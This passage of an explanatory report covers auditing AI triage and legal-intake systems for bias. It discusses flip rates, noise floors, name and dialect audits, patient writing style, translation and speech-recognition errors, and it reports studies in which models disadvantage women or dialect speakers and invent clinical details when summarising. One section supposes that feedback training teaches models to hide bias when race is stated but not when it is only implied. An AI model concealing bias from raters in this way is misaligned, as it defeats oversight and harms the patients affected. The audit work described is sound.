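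The same method can show whether a system asks different patients different questions. The FETCH test did not examine this because it never varied who the applicant was. *LexPilot* (2026), a test of how legal models question laypeople in Chinese civil cases, uses simulated clients, each with an age, gender, occupation, location and personality. A hospital could build similar simulated patients, give two of them the same illness and opening words, and compare the questions each one gets.

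Some differences in what a system asks different patients would be good medicine. A system should ask a young woman with abdominal pain whether she might be pregnant, and has no reason to ask a man. But if it asks men with nausea about chest pressure and doesn't ask women, it will miss heart attacks in women that it would have found in men. Clinicians therefore have to decide which differences are justified. They should also read some conversations with real patients, because simulated patients behave as a language model predicts such people would, and real patients may leave out different things.

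## Testing whether answers change with race, gender or income

An intake system that asks everyone the right questions can still sort the answers differently depending on who gave them. A hospital or law office can check for this with a counterfactual audit, which changes only the person's apparent identity in a case to see whether the system's answer changes. Researchers ran the same kind of test on nurses, using filmed actors, and on lawyers, using invented names. The test is much cheaper with software, which can assess one case thousands of times. In one audit described below, the answers from commercial AI services cost less than $15.

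Published audits differ on how much AI models' answers change with race, gender and income. Some of the difference comes from how researchers ran the audits, so an office needs to understand the method before it relies on a result or runs its own test.

### How a model could learn bias and hide it

If doctors write more sceptically about Black patients' pain, or websites repeat the false belief that Black people have thicker skin, a language model can learn those associations from its pretraining data. Early models learned some of them. In 2021, GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended different pain treatment for different groups in Q-Pain, a set of written cases. In 2023, commercial chatbots repeated debunked claims about race and the body.

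Developers then train the model further, partly by having people rate its answers. A rater who sees the model refuse pain relief to someone the case describes as "a Black woman" may well mark the answer down. The same rater is less likely to notice a problem if the case gives only the name Tamika or the address of a homeless shelter. This training could therefore make the model careful when a case states a patient's race or income, without changing how it responds to indirect clues.

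Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, suggest that such training teaches models to be careful when a case states the patient's race or sex. They tested this only indirectly. If models hide their bias when a case states the patient's race, the bias should reappear when the case gives only a name. It did not reappear in their audit, but names are only one indirect cue, and earlier research found that dialect alone can trigger racist decisions.

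### Choosing cases

An audit needs cases in which the answer could plausibly change. A model that sends every stroke patient straight to a doctor will treat all groups equally on strokes, but that reveals little about how it treats patients with vague abdominal pain.

Each test case must also require the model to make a judgement. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain score and asked four models to rate the pain. The models copied the patient's number in 61% to 100% of their answers, so an audit with those cases would have found no bias in pain ratings. The researchers then removed the score and described behaviour instead, such as pacing or grimacing. A hospital that records pain scores at intake should test both versions, since the score may protect patients whose pain the model would otherwise underrate.

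Auditors should decide in advance which differences are legitimate. Legal aid eligibility depends on income, for example, so a legal aid office should test for class bias by comparing eligible people, such as a cleaner and a graduate student with the same low income.

### Using labels and several names

The simplest way to vary identity is to state it, as in "a 38-year-old Black woman". The comparison case needs to state the patient's race too, because otherwise auditors cannot separate the effect of being Black from the effect of mentioning race.

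Names are closer to what a real intake system receives, but a model may react to something about a particular name. In one part of their audit, Young and Matthews used two names for each group. One model, Gemma 3, rated the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men, but almost all of the difference came from one of the two White men, Greg Baker. On the 0-to-10 scale, the other groups' ratings averaged 0.13 points above his but only 0.01 points above Todd Walsh's. If the researchers had used only Greg Baker, they might have reported a bias against White men. The difference between the two names is small, and the researchers did not test it formally, but it shows how an office that uses only one name per group could draw the wrong conclusion.

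A test can also give different results for the same group depending on whether it uses labels or names. Young and Matthews cite a 2026 study by Manuel Tonneau and colleagues, who used 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group changed models' responses in ways that only partly overlapped. An office should test every cue its system will receive.

### Measuring the noise floor

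Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model may give different answers to the same case. The noise floor is how often this happens. The flip rate is the share of answers that change when the auditor changes the person's identity, and it includes these random changes.

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 invented medical cases ten times each and compared every pair of runs of the same case. The main model gave different decisions in 8.7% of pairs. This rate, the noise floor, was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, for which the model had been given no criteria. A high noise floor can therefore be a sign that the question is unclear.

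For a yes-or-no decision, the noise floor depends on how close the case is to the borderline. If the model rates a patient as urgent with probability p, two runs disagree with probability

2 × p × (1 − p).

If a model gives one of two possible answers with probability p, two runs on the same case will disagree 50% of the time when p is 0.5, about 10% when p is 0.95, and never when the model always gives the same answer. Most of the noise therefore comes from borderline cases. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' test, 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision got the same answer all ten times.

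An office needs to measure the noise floor of the model it uses, because the rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across the six models tested, and neither model size nor maker predicted it. Turning off random word choice removed the noise from three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer. But another model, run through an outside company's service, still gave different answers to the same input 2.3% of the time. Taking the majority answer from five runs cut the main model's noise by 39%. An office that wants to use either method should turn it on before the audit, so that it tests the system its applicants will use.

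### An example with a 12% flip rate

Suppose a hospital gives a model 1,000 cases, describing the patient once as White and once as Black, and asks whether the patient needs urgent care. The two answers differ in 120 cases, a flip rate of 12%. When the hospital reruns both versions unchanged, 9% of the answers change.

It would be natural to conclude that race affects 3% of patients, but the arithmetic is less simple. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no answer,

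expected flip rate = average noise floor of the two versions + average of (shift)²,

where the shift is how much the change of identity alters the probability of an urgent rating in a given case. An excess of three percentage points means that the squared shifts average 0.03, and quite different patterns could produce this. Race might completely determine the answer in 30 of the 1,000 cases, since 30 × 1² = 30. Or it might shift the probability by 50 percentage points in 120 cases, since 120 × 0.5² is also 30. If every shift went against Black patients, they would receive 30 fewer urgent ratings in the first situation and 60 fewer in the second.

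Squaring makes small shifts hard to see in the flip rate. If the model were ten percentage points less likely to rate each Black patient as urgent, the flip rate would rise by only one point. Yet Black patients would get 100 fewer urgent ratings per 1,000 cases, a larger gap than the nurses showed between White and Hispanic actors.

A flip rate no higher than the noise floor is therefore not evidence of fairness, and it can hide a large bias if the auditor measures the noise for only one group. Suppose a model rates a borderline case as urgent 50% of the time for a White patient and 30% of the time for an identical Black patient. Two runs of the White version will disagree 50% of the time, which is its noise floor. The White and Black versions will also disagree 50% of the time (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3), so race seems to have no effect, although the Black patient is much less likely to be seen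 quickly. The bias shows up when the auditor also measures the noise floor for the Black version, which is 42%, because the flip rate is higher than the average of the two floors, 46%.

The strength of the evidence also depends on sample size. In the example, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 12% and 9% about 3% of the time. With only 100 cases, the same percentages would be weak evidence of a real difference.

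### Checking the direction

The best way to find a consistent disadvantage is to count which group got the less urgent rating each time the answer changed. If the 120 changes were all noise, each group should get that rating about 60 times. If Black patients get it 75 times and White patients 45, chance would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time. The hospital can run this test with one answer for each version of each case. It would need about 1,000 cases to have a good chance of detecting a bias of this size.

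An even split can hide bias in particular kinds of case. A model might rate women as less urgent when they have chest pain and more urgent when they are anxious, and the two effects would cancel out. The hospital should also count the changes separately for the complaints it cares most about. Combinations of race and sex may matter too. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) varied both in emergency triage cases and found that the models showed demographic preferences in particular clinical contexts.

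Each extra comparison increases the chance of a false alarm. An audit of nine models, 23 groups and four questions involves 828 comparisons. With the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about 41 of them would look significant even if no model had any bias. The Holm correction reduces false alarms by tightening the threshold. With seven comparisons, for example, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 ÷ 7, or about 0.007. Another method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false.

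Correcting for multiple comparisons also makes real differences harder to detect. An office with few cases should choose a handful of comparisons before it sees any results and report how large a difference it could have missed.

### Changing the patient's gender

In May 2026, Young and Matthews published *EQUITRIAGE*, an audit that tested five models on 9,346 cases from the Boston emergency database that many developers use. They gave each model two versions of every case, one with a man's name and gender and one with a woman's, and asked for an ESI level. The models changed their answers in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases.

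The table splits each flip rate by direction, using the ratios the researchers report. The last column gives the flip rate after they removed the name, age and gender from both versions.

| Model | Flip rate | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent | Flip rate without identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 11.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
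| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 63.5% |

The researchers treated any flip rate above 5% as more than noise, but they measured the noise floor only for Gemini, where it was 0.4%. The last column roughly indicates the noise in the other models, because removing the name, age and gender should leave the two versions of a case practically identical. By that measure, most of the changes in DeepSeek's, Mistral's and Nemotron's answers may have been noise. However, removing a patient's age can itself add noise by making a case harder to judge.

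A model's flip rate does not show whether its changes favor men or women. DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent more than twice as often as the man. When the researchers removed the patient's identity, that imbalance disappeared, but the flip rate hardly changed. Nemotron had by far the highest flip rate, but its changes went in both directions almost equally. A hospital choosing a model by flip rate alone would have had no reason to prefer Mistral to DeepSeek, though only DeepSeek clearly disadvantaged women.

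The bias was greatest for chest pain, where DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10. A common check, comparing hospital admission rates for women and men to whom DeepSeek gave the same ESI level, would have missed the bias because the rates were almost identical.

Another result suggests that some changes had nothing to do with gender. When the researchers replaced one name with another associated with the same race and gender, such as Keisha with Aaliyah, Gemini changed its answer in 18.5% of cases. They ran this test through a different online service, and that difference may have changed some answers. An office can include such a swap in its own audit to measure how much any change of name affects the model's answers.

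The remedies had mixed results. Telling the models to ignore demographics brought Gemini closer to even treatment, but raised Mistral's flip rate from 12.7% to 34.3% and GPT-4.1-Nano's from 9.9% to 38.1%. Removing patients' names, ages and genders ended DeepSeek's overall bias against women, but made its ratings less accurate. A triage nurse would want to know a patient's age, but when the researchers put it back, DeepSeek again rated women as less urgent somewhat more often than it did men.

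These results come from short written cases with an unusually high share of very sick patients. The models also chose the same triage level as the original nurse less than half the time, so no hospital should have used them for triage in this form anyway.

### Changing race and sex in pain care

Young and Matthews's November audit of pain care was much more reassuring. Their main test used 50 cases from Q-Pain, the set on which GPT-2 and GPT-3 had treated groups differently. Each patient was a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, identified by either a label or a name. The researchers also wrote six cases of their own. Across both sets, they tested 17 models, some with more than one group of settings, for a total of 24 configurations. They collected 58,080 responses and compared those for each group with those for White men.

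None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after the researchers controlled the false discovery rate. In 237 of 238 comparisons on the Q-Pain cases, they could rule out a difference in pain ratings of more than a quarter of a point. Changing the identity altered answers only slightly more often than running the same case again.

Six differences remained significant after a less strict correction applied within each configuration, and all of them favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with its reasoning mode on offered an opioid to Black men about ten percentage points more often than to White men. The six differences appeared only when the case stated the patient's race. That fits the idea that later training makes models careful about racial labels, but the models did not underrate Black or Hispanic patients when the case gave only names.

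The results for opioids are much less certain. With the six cases they wrote themselves, the researchers could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. In 68 of the 238 comparisons using Q-Pain cases, they could not exclude a five-point difference in how often the model offered an opioid. The gap in human prescribing described earlier could be about four points, so a model could have a similar bias without this audit detecting it.

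The choice of model affected the recommended treatment far more than the patient's identity did. For the same White man, one model recommended the higher opioid dose in 6% of its answers and another in 93%. Two copies of Gemma 3, one compressed to run on a local computer and the other supplied by an online service, differed by about 25 percentage points. So a hospital can't rely on an audit of a different configuration, and it should repeat its own audit when a vendor changes the model or its settings.

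The audit did not include the most capable models of late 2026. It also used short English prompts and made the models answer in a fixed format, so bias could still appear in longer conversations.

### Income, homelessness and psychiatric history

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published the largest of these audits in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations (Mount Sinai, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, 2025). The models more often recommended CT or MRI scans for patients described as high-income, and more often recommended no further tests for those described as low-income.

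UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the models tended to recommend more care for other groups. They were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, even when the case did not call for it. More care does not always help, for example when a psychiatric referral delays an ECG for a homeless man with chest pain.

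An earlier, smaller version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), used 500 cases and compared each group with patients whose background the case did not mention. The biggest differences were in mental health assessments, which GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend for homeless patients. The differences in urgency were small. Across all nine models, Black, homeless, Native American and transgender patients got fewer than two extra urgent ratings per 100 cases.

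The comparison with an unlabelled patient is a weakness, because part of the difference may come from mentioning any background at all. Random variation is a less likely explanation, since it largely cancels out in averages over so many answers.

None of these audits shows whether a changed answer would have hurt a real patient. Philip Jarrett and colleagues addressed this in a 2026 audit of emergency triage that took patients' outcomes into account. According to Young and Matthews' summary, models changed patients' priority in harmful ways when the case mentioned a psychiatric history, homelessness, substance use, frequent visits or the patient's age, but not when it mentioned race, language or insurance status.

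This result matters for intake because patients' records often contain such details, and staff may not think of them as part of a patient's identity. They are also harder to remove than a name, because homelessness may change which treatment is practical and a psychiatric history may explain a symptom. A hospital could instead run each test case with and without the detail, and ask clinicians whether the detail should have changed the urgency. The wording of the notes may matter too. In *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), Young and Matthews report that stigmatising language in medical notes pushed models towards less aggressive treatment.

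### Testing ChatGPT Health

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested a product that patients use directly. They wrote 60 cases and made 16 versions of each by varying the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced a barrier to care, and whether the message included a remark that might sway the answer.

Race and gender had no statistically significant effect, but the test could have missed a large one. In clear-cut cases that needed a doctor within two days, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health undertriaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of White patients. The odds ratio was 1.96, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.51 to 7.53, so the true odds of undertriage for Black patients could have been anywhere from about half to more than seven times those for White patients. The figures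 for women and men were the same as those for Black and White patients.

Another problem with the comparison by race is that the prompts stated the patient's race only when the patient was Black, so the "White" patients were patients of unstated race. The researchers also ran each version only once, so they could not measure how much the answers varied by chance.

The swaying remark had a much clearer effect. Among cases on the border between two levels, the share of answers that shifted rose from 3.3% to 13.3% when the remark was included. If people from some groups are more likely to play down their symptoms, or to repeat a relative's reassurance, a system that treats stated race fairly could still give them worse advice. The study did not test whether groups differ in this way.

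This study's widely repeated finding that ChatGPT Health undertriaged 51.6% of emergencies is based on only two conditions. The tool undertriaged 28 of 32 versions of an asthma attack and five of 32 versions of a diabetic emergency. When the researchers added four easily recognised emergencies, including a stroke and meningitis, it sent the patient to the emergency department all 128 times. One reviewer pointed out that running 16 versions of a case adds little information if the variations hardly affect the answer. An office planning an audit should therefore add more cases before adding more versions of each.

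### Why the audits disagree

Newer models may be less biased. The contrast between GPT-3 and current models on Q-Pain supports this, but Q-Pain has been public since 2021, so the newer models may have seen its cases in training. Model generation also can't fully explain why results differ between studies. Both audits by Young and Matthews appeared in 2026 and used broadly similar models from some of the same companies, yet only the triage audit found a clear disadvantage for women.

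The decision being tested probably matters more. In the pain audit, the medical facts of the case explained 79% to 99% of the variation in pain ratings, which left little room for identity to have an effect. Mental health referrals depend more on judgement, and Omar and colleagues found the largest differences there. Similarly, nurses treated racial groups differently for some complaints that rely on judgement.

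The audits that found large or harmful effects mostly found them for homelessness, psychiatric history and income. Those that tested only race and sex found smaller effects or none, except for the bias against women in two of the five triage models. One plausible explanation is that developers have worked harder to prevent racial bias than bias against homeless people, but none of these audits tested this.

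Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how researchers count. The same model can have a flip rate of 43.8% and a gap of only two percentage points between women and men. In EQUITRIAGE, with the standard prompt that produced the 43.8%, the shares of women and men placed in the two most urgent levels differed by no more than 2.4 points for any model. That is close to the small differences in urgency that Omar and colleagues found earlier, so with this prompt the results conflict much less on average urgency than the headline figures suggest. Some other prompts widened the gap, to as much as 7.5 points for DeepSeek when it was told to reason step by step.

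Together, these audits make it unlikely that current models rate most Black patients or most women as much less urgent when a short case description states their race or gender. The audits don't rule out smaller biases, which could still affect many people in a busy hospital, or larger biases involving particular complaints or homeless people.

### Advice by name and legal intake

Name audits outside medicine are relevant to law offices because they cover advice, loans and jobs rather than symptoms. In 2024, Alejandro Salinas, Amit Haim and Julian Nyarko used 42 prompt templates to ask a model for advice about people with different names. Young and Matthews report that the advice was worse for names associated with racial minorities and women, and worst for names associated with Black women.

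More recent results are mixed. Young and Matthews cite a 2026 audit of hiring, lending and medical triage by Siddharth Vohra and Manikandan Ravikiran, who registered their plan in advance and changed only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. Asking the model to rank applicants against each other instead of rating them one at a time mattered about as much as changing the names. In another 2026 study, Kalyan Bhetwal and colleagues found consistent name bias in 300,000 answers from six models, but the models were filling in blanks, a very different task from deciding who gets a lawyer.

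A legal aid office might ask a model to rate tenants by judging whether each one meets its criteria, or to rank them by choosing ten new clients from 40 eligible tenants. The office should audit whichever method it will use, because a model that treats names equally in one may not do so in the other.

Legal intake tools have been tested this way much less than medical models, judging by two of the best documented. The published tests of Missouri Tenant Help and FETCH measured whether the tools sorted problems correctly, but did not vary the applicant's identity while keeping the problem the same. FETCH's high accuracy therefore doesn't show whether it would send Lakisha Washington and Emily Walsh to the same kind of lawyer if they had the same problem.

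A legal aid office could run that test on its own past requests. It would choose requests near the limits of its criteria, remove identifying details, and add several names for each group. It would then record whether the tool accepted the case, rejected it or asked another question, and which category it chose. It would also count rejections separately for each group, because staff may never review them. Extra questions can matter too, if people give up before answering them.

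Few offices have 1,000 suitable requests, but several could pool theirs if they use the same tool. The vendor could then run the audit for all of them. Each office would supply its own criteria, because a tool might treat names equally under one office's precise rules but unequally under another's instruction to accept "deserving" tenants.

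## Testing with the way people write and speak

A counterfactual audit usually changes a name or a label and leaves the rest of the case unchanged. Real applicants also differ in how they write and speak. A tenant who skips the race question still describes her problem in her own dialect, with her own spelling, and at whatever length she thinks will help. Clinic staff react to these differences when they answer messages, and an AI intake system may do the same.

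### Dialect and stereotypes

In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed in *Nature* that the language models of the time were biased by people's dialect. They gave models pairs of tweets with the same intent, one in Standard American English and one in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar. The models linked the AAVE versions to more negative traits, such as laziness. Making models larger or training them on human feedback did little to reduce this bias.

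Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, ran a similar test with somewhat newer models, including DeepSeek-V3. The models scored 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. They again rated the AAVE tweets worse, and the gap grew when both versions appeared side by side. A legal aid office that asks a model to choose ten clients from 40 tenants is also asking it to compare people side by side. But scoring a tweet for rudeness is very different from deciding an eviction case, so the study shows a risk without showing how large it is at intake.

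Naming the dialect made the gap even larger. This is evidence against the idea that models are always more careful when a group is explicitly labelled.

A model can also treat a dialect differently without guessing the writer's race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) translated requests for health, legal and salary advice into AAVE. One request began "I done had unexplained weight loss". When asked to guess the race of these writers, one model, OLMo 2, never answered that they were Black. Yet its advice changed more with dialect than the advice of the two other models did. Removing a model's racial stereotypes would therefore not guarantee that it gives the same advice in both dialects.

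### The same illness in three voices

Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, measured how much storytelling style affects diagnosis. They took 1,000 questions written for the US medical licensing exam and had a language model retell each one in three voices. The clinical voice reads like a doctor's notes. The socioeconomic voice is that of a patient worried about money and work, and the cultural voice is that of a patient who talks about family and tradition and describes the body in metaphors. An automated check confirmed that each retelling kept every original fact, and three doctors who read 300 retellings found no facts missing or altered.

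Twelve open models, which anyone can download and run, then chose a diagnosis or next step from four options. On average they were right 63.5% of the time for the clinical voice, 54.6% for the socioeconomic voice and 53.1% for the cultural voice. Accuracy was 9.6 percentage points lower for the patients' voices than for the clinical voice (interval 8.2 to 11.0), which means 26% more wrong answers. Every model did worse with the patients' voices. The larger models were more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell about as much as that of the smaller ones.

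One case describes a 53-year-old shopkeeper with Pick's disease, a form of dementia. In the clinical version, he denies hallucinations, and eight of 11 models got the diagnosis right. In the cultural version, he says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." Eight of the 11 chose Lewy body dementia, a disease known for visual hallucinations. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models mistook the metaphor for a symptom.

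The metaphor can't be the whole explanation. In the socioeconomic version, the man says plainly that he "ain't seeing things", and the complete original case follows his account. Eight of the 11 models still chose Lewy body dementia.

The retellings also differed in more than style. The patients' versions were written in the first person and were over twice as long as the clinical ones, and most added some medically relevant detail, such as a home remedy. The researchers had also set the model to write them with more randomness. Length and added detail did not explain the gap. It was 6.5 points on the 106 questions where both patients' versions stated the age and added at most one relevant detail, and 6.8 points on 84 questions where the socioeconomic retelling included the entire original case. The loss from style alone may therefore be closer to six or seven points, though the researchers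 could not fully separate style from the way they generated the text.

The results are a poor guide to what would happen at a particular clinic. No real patient wrote the accounts, and few would write that the names of things hide "like shy birds in a thicket". The models chose the one best answer to exam questions, rather than judging how soon someone needs to be seen, as they would in triage. They were also far smaller than the leading commercial models, although a hospital that wants to keep patients' data on its own computers might well use one of this size.

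### Rewriting the patient's account

Singh and colleagues compared several remedies in the 11 models that could carry out all of them. The gap is the difference between accuracy with the clinical voice and average accuracy with the two patients' voices.

| Method | Clinical voice | Patients' voices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Instruction to ignore the patient's style | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
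| Reason step by step | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 |
| Extract the facts into a form, then answer | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |
| Rewrite as a clinical summary, then answer | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |

The researchers instructed the models not to let language style, health literacy or cultural framing influence them. This narrowed the gap slightly by making answers to the clinical voice worse. They tried only one wording, so another might work better.

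Extracting the facts into a form halved the gap but made answers worse for everyone, because the form kept only 80% of the facts from the clinical voice and 72% to 73% from the patients' voices. The prompt also had the models leave out home remedies, but these can matter if they interact with a drug. A form with better fields might lose less information.

In the rewriting method, the model first turns the patient's account into a short clinical summary and then answers from the summary alone. Compared with answering directly, this halved the gap, raising accuracy by 3.9 points for the patients' voices and lowering it by 1.2 points for the clinical voice.

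Rewriting and step-by-step reasoning both reached 58.6% accuracy for the patients' voices, but reasoning did better for the clinical voice. A hospital choosing between them on accuracy should therefore prefer reasoning, despite a wider gap between the voices, because it serves one group better and the other equally well. Using both might be better still, but the researchers did not test that.

Rewriting also introduces invented details. About 34% of the summaries of patients' voices gave a numerical age that the account did not contain, and half of those ages were off by eight years or more. A vital sign, test result or dose that the patient never mentioned appeared in 29% of summaries for the socioeconomic voice and 19% for the cultural voice. Stock phrases such as "no known drug allergies" were common, and a nurse who relied on that statement could give a patient a dangerous drug. The best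 model invented details in 5% of these summaries and the worst in 39%.

A hospital can reduce this risk by showing staff the patient's own words beside the summary. Simple software can also flag any number in the summary that is not in the original message. Omissions are harder to spot, and they seem to explain the gap that remained after rewriting. Summaries of messages in the clinical voice kept 96% of the medical facts, compared with 84% and 81% for the patients' voices. When the researchers adjusted for the lost facts, the remaining gap disappeared.

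### Typing errors and tone

Smaller changes in wording can also alter advice. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) edited about 200 patient questions, some from invented cancer cases and some from Reddit. They asked four models, including GPT-4, what the patient should do. The table gives results for one decision, whether to manage the problem at home. The figures are percentage points above the results from running the original message again.

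| Change to the message | Advice changed | Patient who needed care wrongly switched to home care |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Dramatic language did the most harm. It may also affect women more often, because earlier research has linked expressive and hesitant writing to women. Even the extra spaces produced about 7% more errors for women than for men. However, the women and men had asked about different problems, which may explain some of that difference.

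The researchers used typing errors and extra spaces as a crude substitute for the writing of people with limited English or little experience of computers. A Spanish speaker writing in English is more likely to choose an unusual word or tense than to add extra spaces, and the study did not test such phrasing.

Its successor, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), compares 7,356 judgements from ten physicians with about 226,000 answers from five models. On unaltered cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority view 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). When the patient's language was more colourful, accuracy fell by 10.1 points for GPT-4o and 15.9 points for Qwen2.5-32B.

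A change of tone can be medically relevant, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same. Averaged over changes in tone and gender, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 1.3 for MedGemma-27B, a medical model. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but the comparison favours them, because their score was unlikely to change much on cases chosen because their majority view stayed the same. The models' losses are still good evidence that tone affects them in cases where it should not.

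The 2025 study found that altered messages led models to withhold care, but the models in *Sense and Sensitivity* recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and the changes often increased this tendency. A hospital therefore can't assume that an anxious or dramatic patient will always get a less urgent rating, and it should count ratings that are too urgent as well as those that aren't urgent enough.

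### Newer models and other languages

No one appears to have run Singh and colleagues' retellings on any of the most capable models available. The closest evidence on English style comes from Tonneau and colleagues' study, which included GPT-5.2. The model's advice depended slightly on how hard the text was to read. Each extra school grade of reading difficulty made it 0.5 percentage points more likely to advise seeing a doctor, so writing a message five grades more simply would lower the chance by 2.5 points. In legal advice, the effect was smaller and in the opposite direction.

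These results suggest that stronger models are less sensitive to English style, but the test used short questions with yes-or-no answers. A long, rambling account might affect GPT-5.2 more. Dialect's effects differed the most from those of the other cues the study compared. An audit using only one kind of cue would have got the direction of the racial gap wrong in about a third of cases.

Changing the language had a much larger effect on another recent model. Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, described a persistent headache, blurred vision and nausea to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages, 30 times in each. The model recommended an emergency room in 30% of the English and Arabic runs and none of the Japanese or Hindi runs, although it rated the severity nearly the same in every language. With 30 runs per language, chance would produce a gap that large between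 two languages about 0.2% of the time.

Wong concludes that the model used the language to guess which country the patient was in. Adding one sentence that placed the patient in the United States raised the emergency-room rate by up to 77 percentage points for languages other than English. Placing an English speaker in Tokyo lowered the rate from 30% to 6.7%. The study covers only one set of symptoms, but a hospital or law office can include its location in the model's instructions at no cost.

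An office could instead translate every message into English before the model sorts it. When Wong translated the Japanese message back into English, the model recommended an emergency room about as often as it had for the original English. But that was one simple message, and others may not survive translation. Spanish speakers can use "intoxicado" for someone who is ill from something they ate. A literal translation as "intoxicated" could make a poisoning look like drunkenness, and staff who read only the English would have no way to notice the error.

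### Speech recognition by accent

Telephone systems usually add a step, because software has to turn the call into text before a language model can sort it. Researchers measure the quality of that text by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken.

Koenecke and colleagues (2020) found average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers in five commercial speech recognition systems. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, tested the 2022 versions of four commercial systems. They found error rates of 20% for African American speakers, 15% for White speakers and 23% for Mexican American speakers, but each group had only four speakers.

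More recent tests mostly cover open systems. For *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) recorded people acting out customer service calls in 14 accents and tested 12 systems on the recordings. The table shows some of the results.

| Accent or dialect | Average of 12 systems | Most accurate system |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 7.1% | 5.0% |
| Southern US | 8.8% | 6.4% |
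| African American Vernacular | 10.1% | 7.2% |
| Mexican | 12.2% | 9.3% |
| Indian | 13.9% | 10.3% |
| Scottish | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Chinese | 14.6% | 10.3% |

The study had only 10 to 16 speakers per accent, so one unclear speaker could shift a figure noticeably. The overall pattern is more reliable, because most of the systems had trouble with the same accents.

Having everyone read the same sentences removes differences in vocabulary. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) used such recordings to compare nine systems, and all nine made the most errors for Black speakers. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had an error rate of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for White speakers. Whisper large-v3 had a much smaller gap, at 10.3% and 9.4%, but an office that picked it for that reason would get more errors for both groups.

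Whisper also made up words, mostly for speakers with Indian accents. It turned "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" into "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". An invented sentence is more dangerous than a garbled one, because staff who read it have no reason to doubt it. Pauses can also widen the gap between accents. When the researchers inserted silence into recordings, the smallest Whisper model's errors increased up to fourfold for African accents and hardly at all for Canadian ones. Callers often pause, for example to find a court notice or search for an English word.

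Ordinary speech recognition software is close to useless for some dialects. *TRIDENT* (2025), a paper on emergency calls in the Caribbean, cites a test in which a standard Whisper model got 89% of words wrong in Jamaican Patois. A smaller version trained on recordings of Patois still got 30% wrong, too many for an unsupervised emergency line. *Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (2026) reports that accuracy also drops substantially for slurred speech. Slurred speech is a common sign of stroke, so the software may work worst for some of the callers who most need an ambulance.

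### How one misheard word changes the result

Word error rate counts every mistake equally. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who reports that "there is some extra bleeding" after an operation, which the software records as "there isn't". If that were the only error in a 300-word call, the word error rate would be 0.3%. Several of the researchers work for Ufonia, a company whose AI agent telephones patients after cataract surgery. The team asked two clinicians to judge 298 transcription errors from Ufonia's calls and from mock consultations, and found that word error rate was a poor guide to which errors mattered medically.

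Suppose a man calls a hospital line and says, "I can't feel my left arm." Sudden numbness can mean a stroke, so a system that follows the ESI handbook should treat him as high-risk, at level 2. If the software transcribes his words as "I can feel my left arm", the transcript no longer describes an emergency. The system then estimates how many tests he will need and may put him at level 4 or 5.

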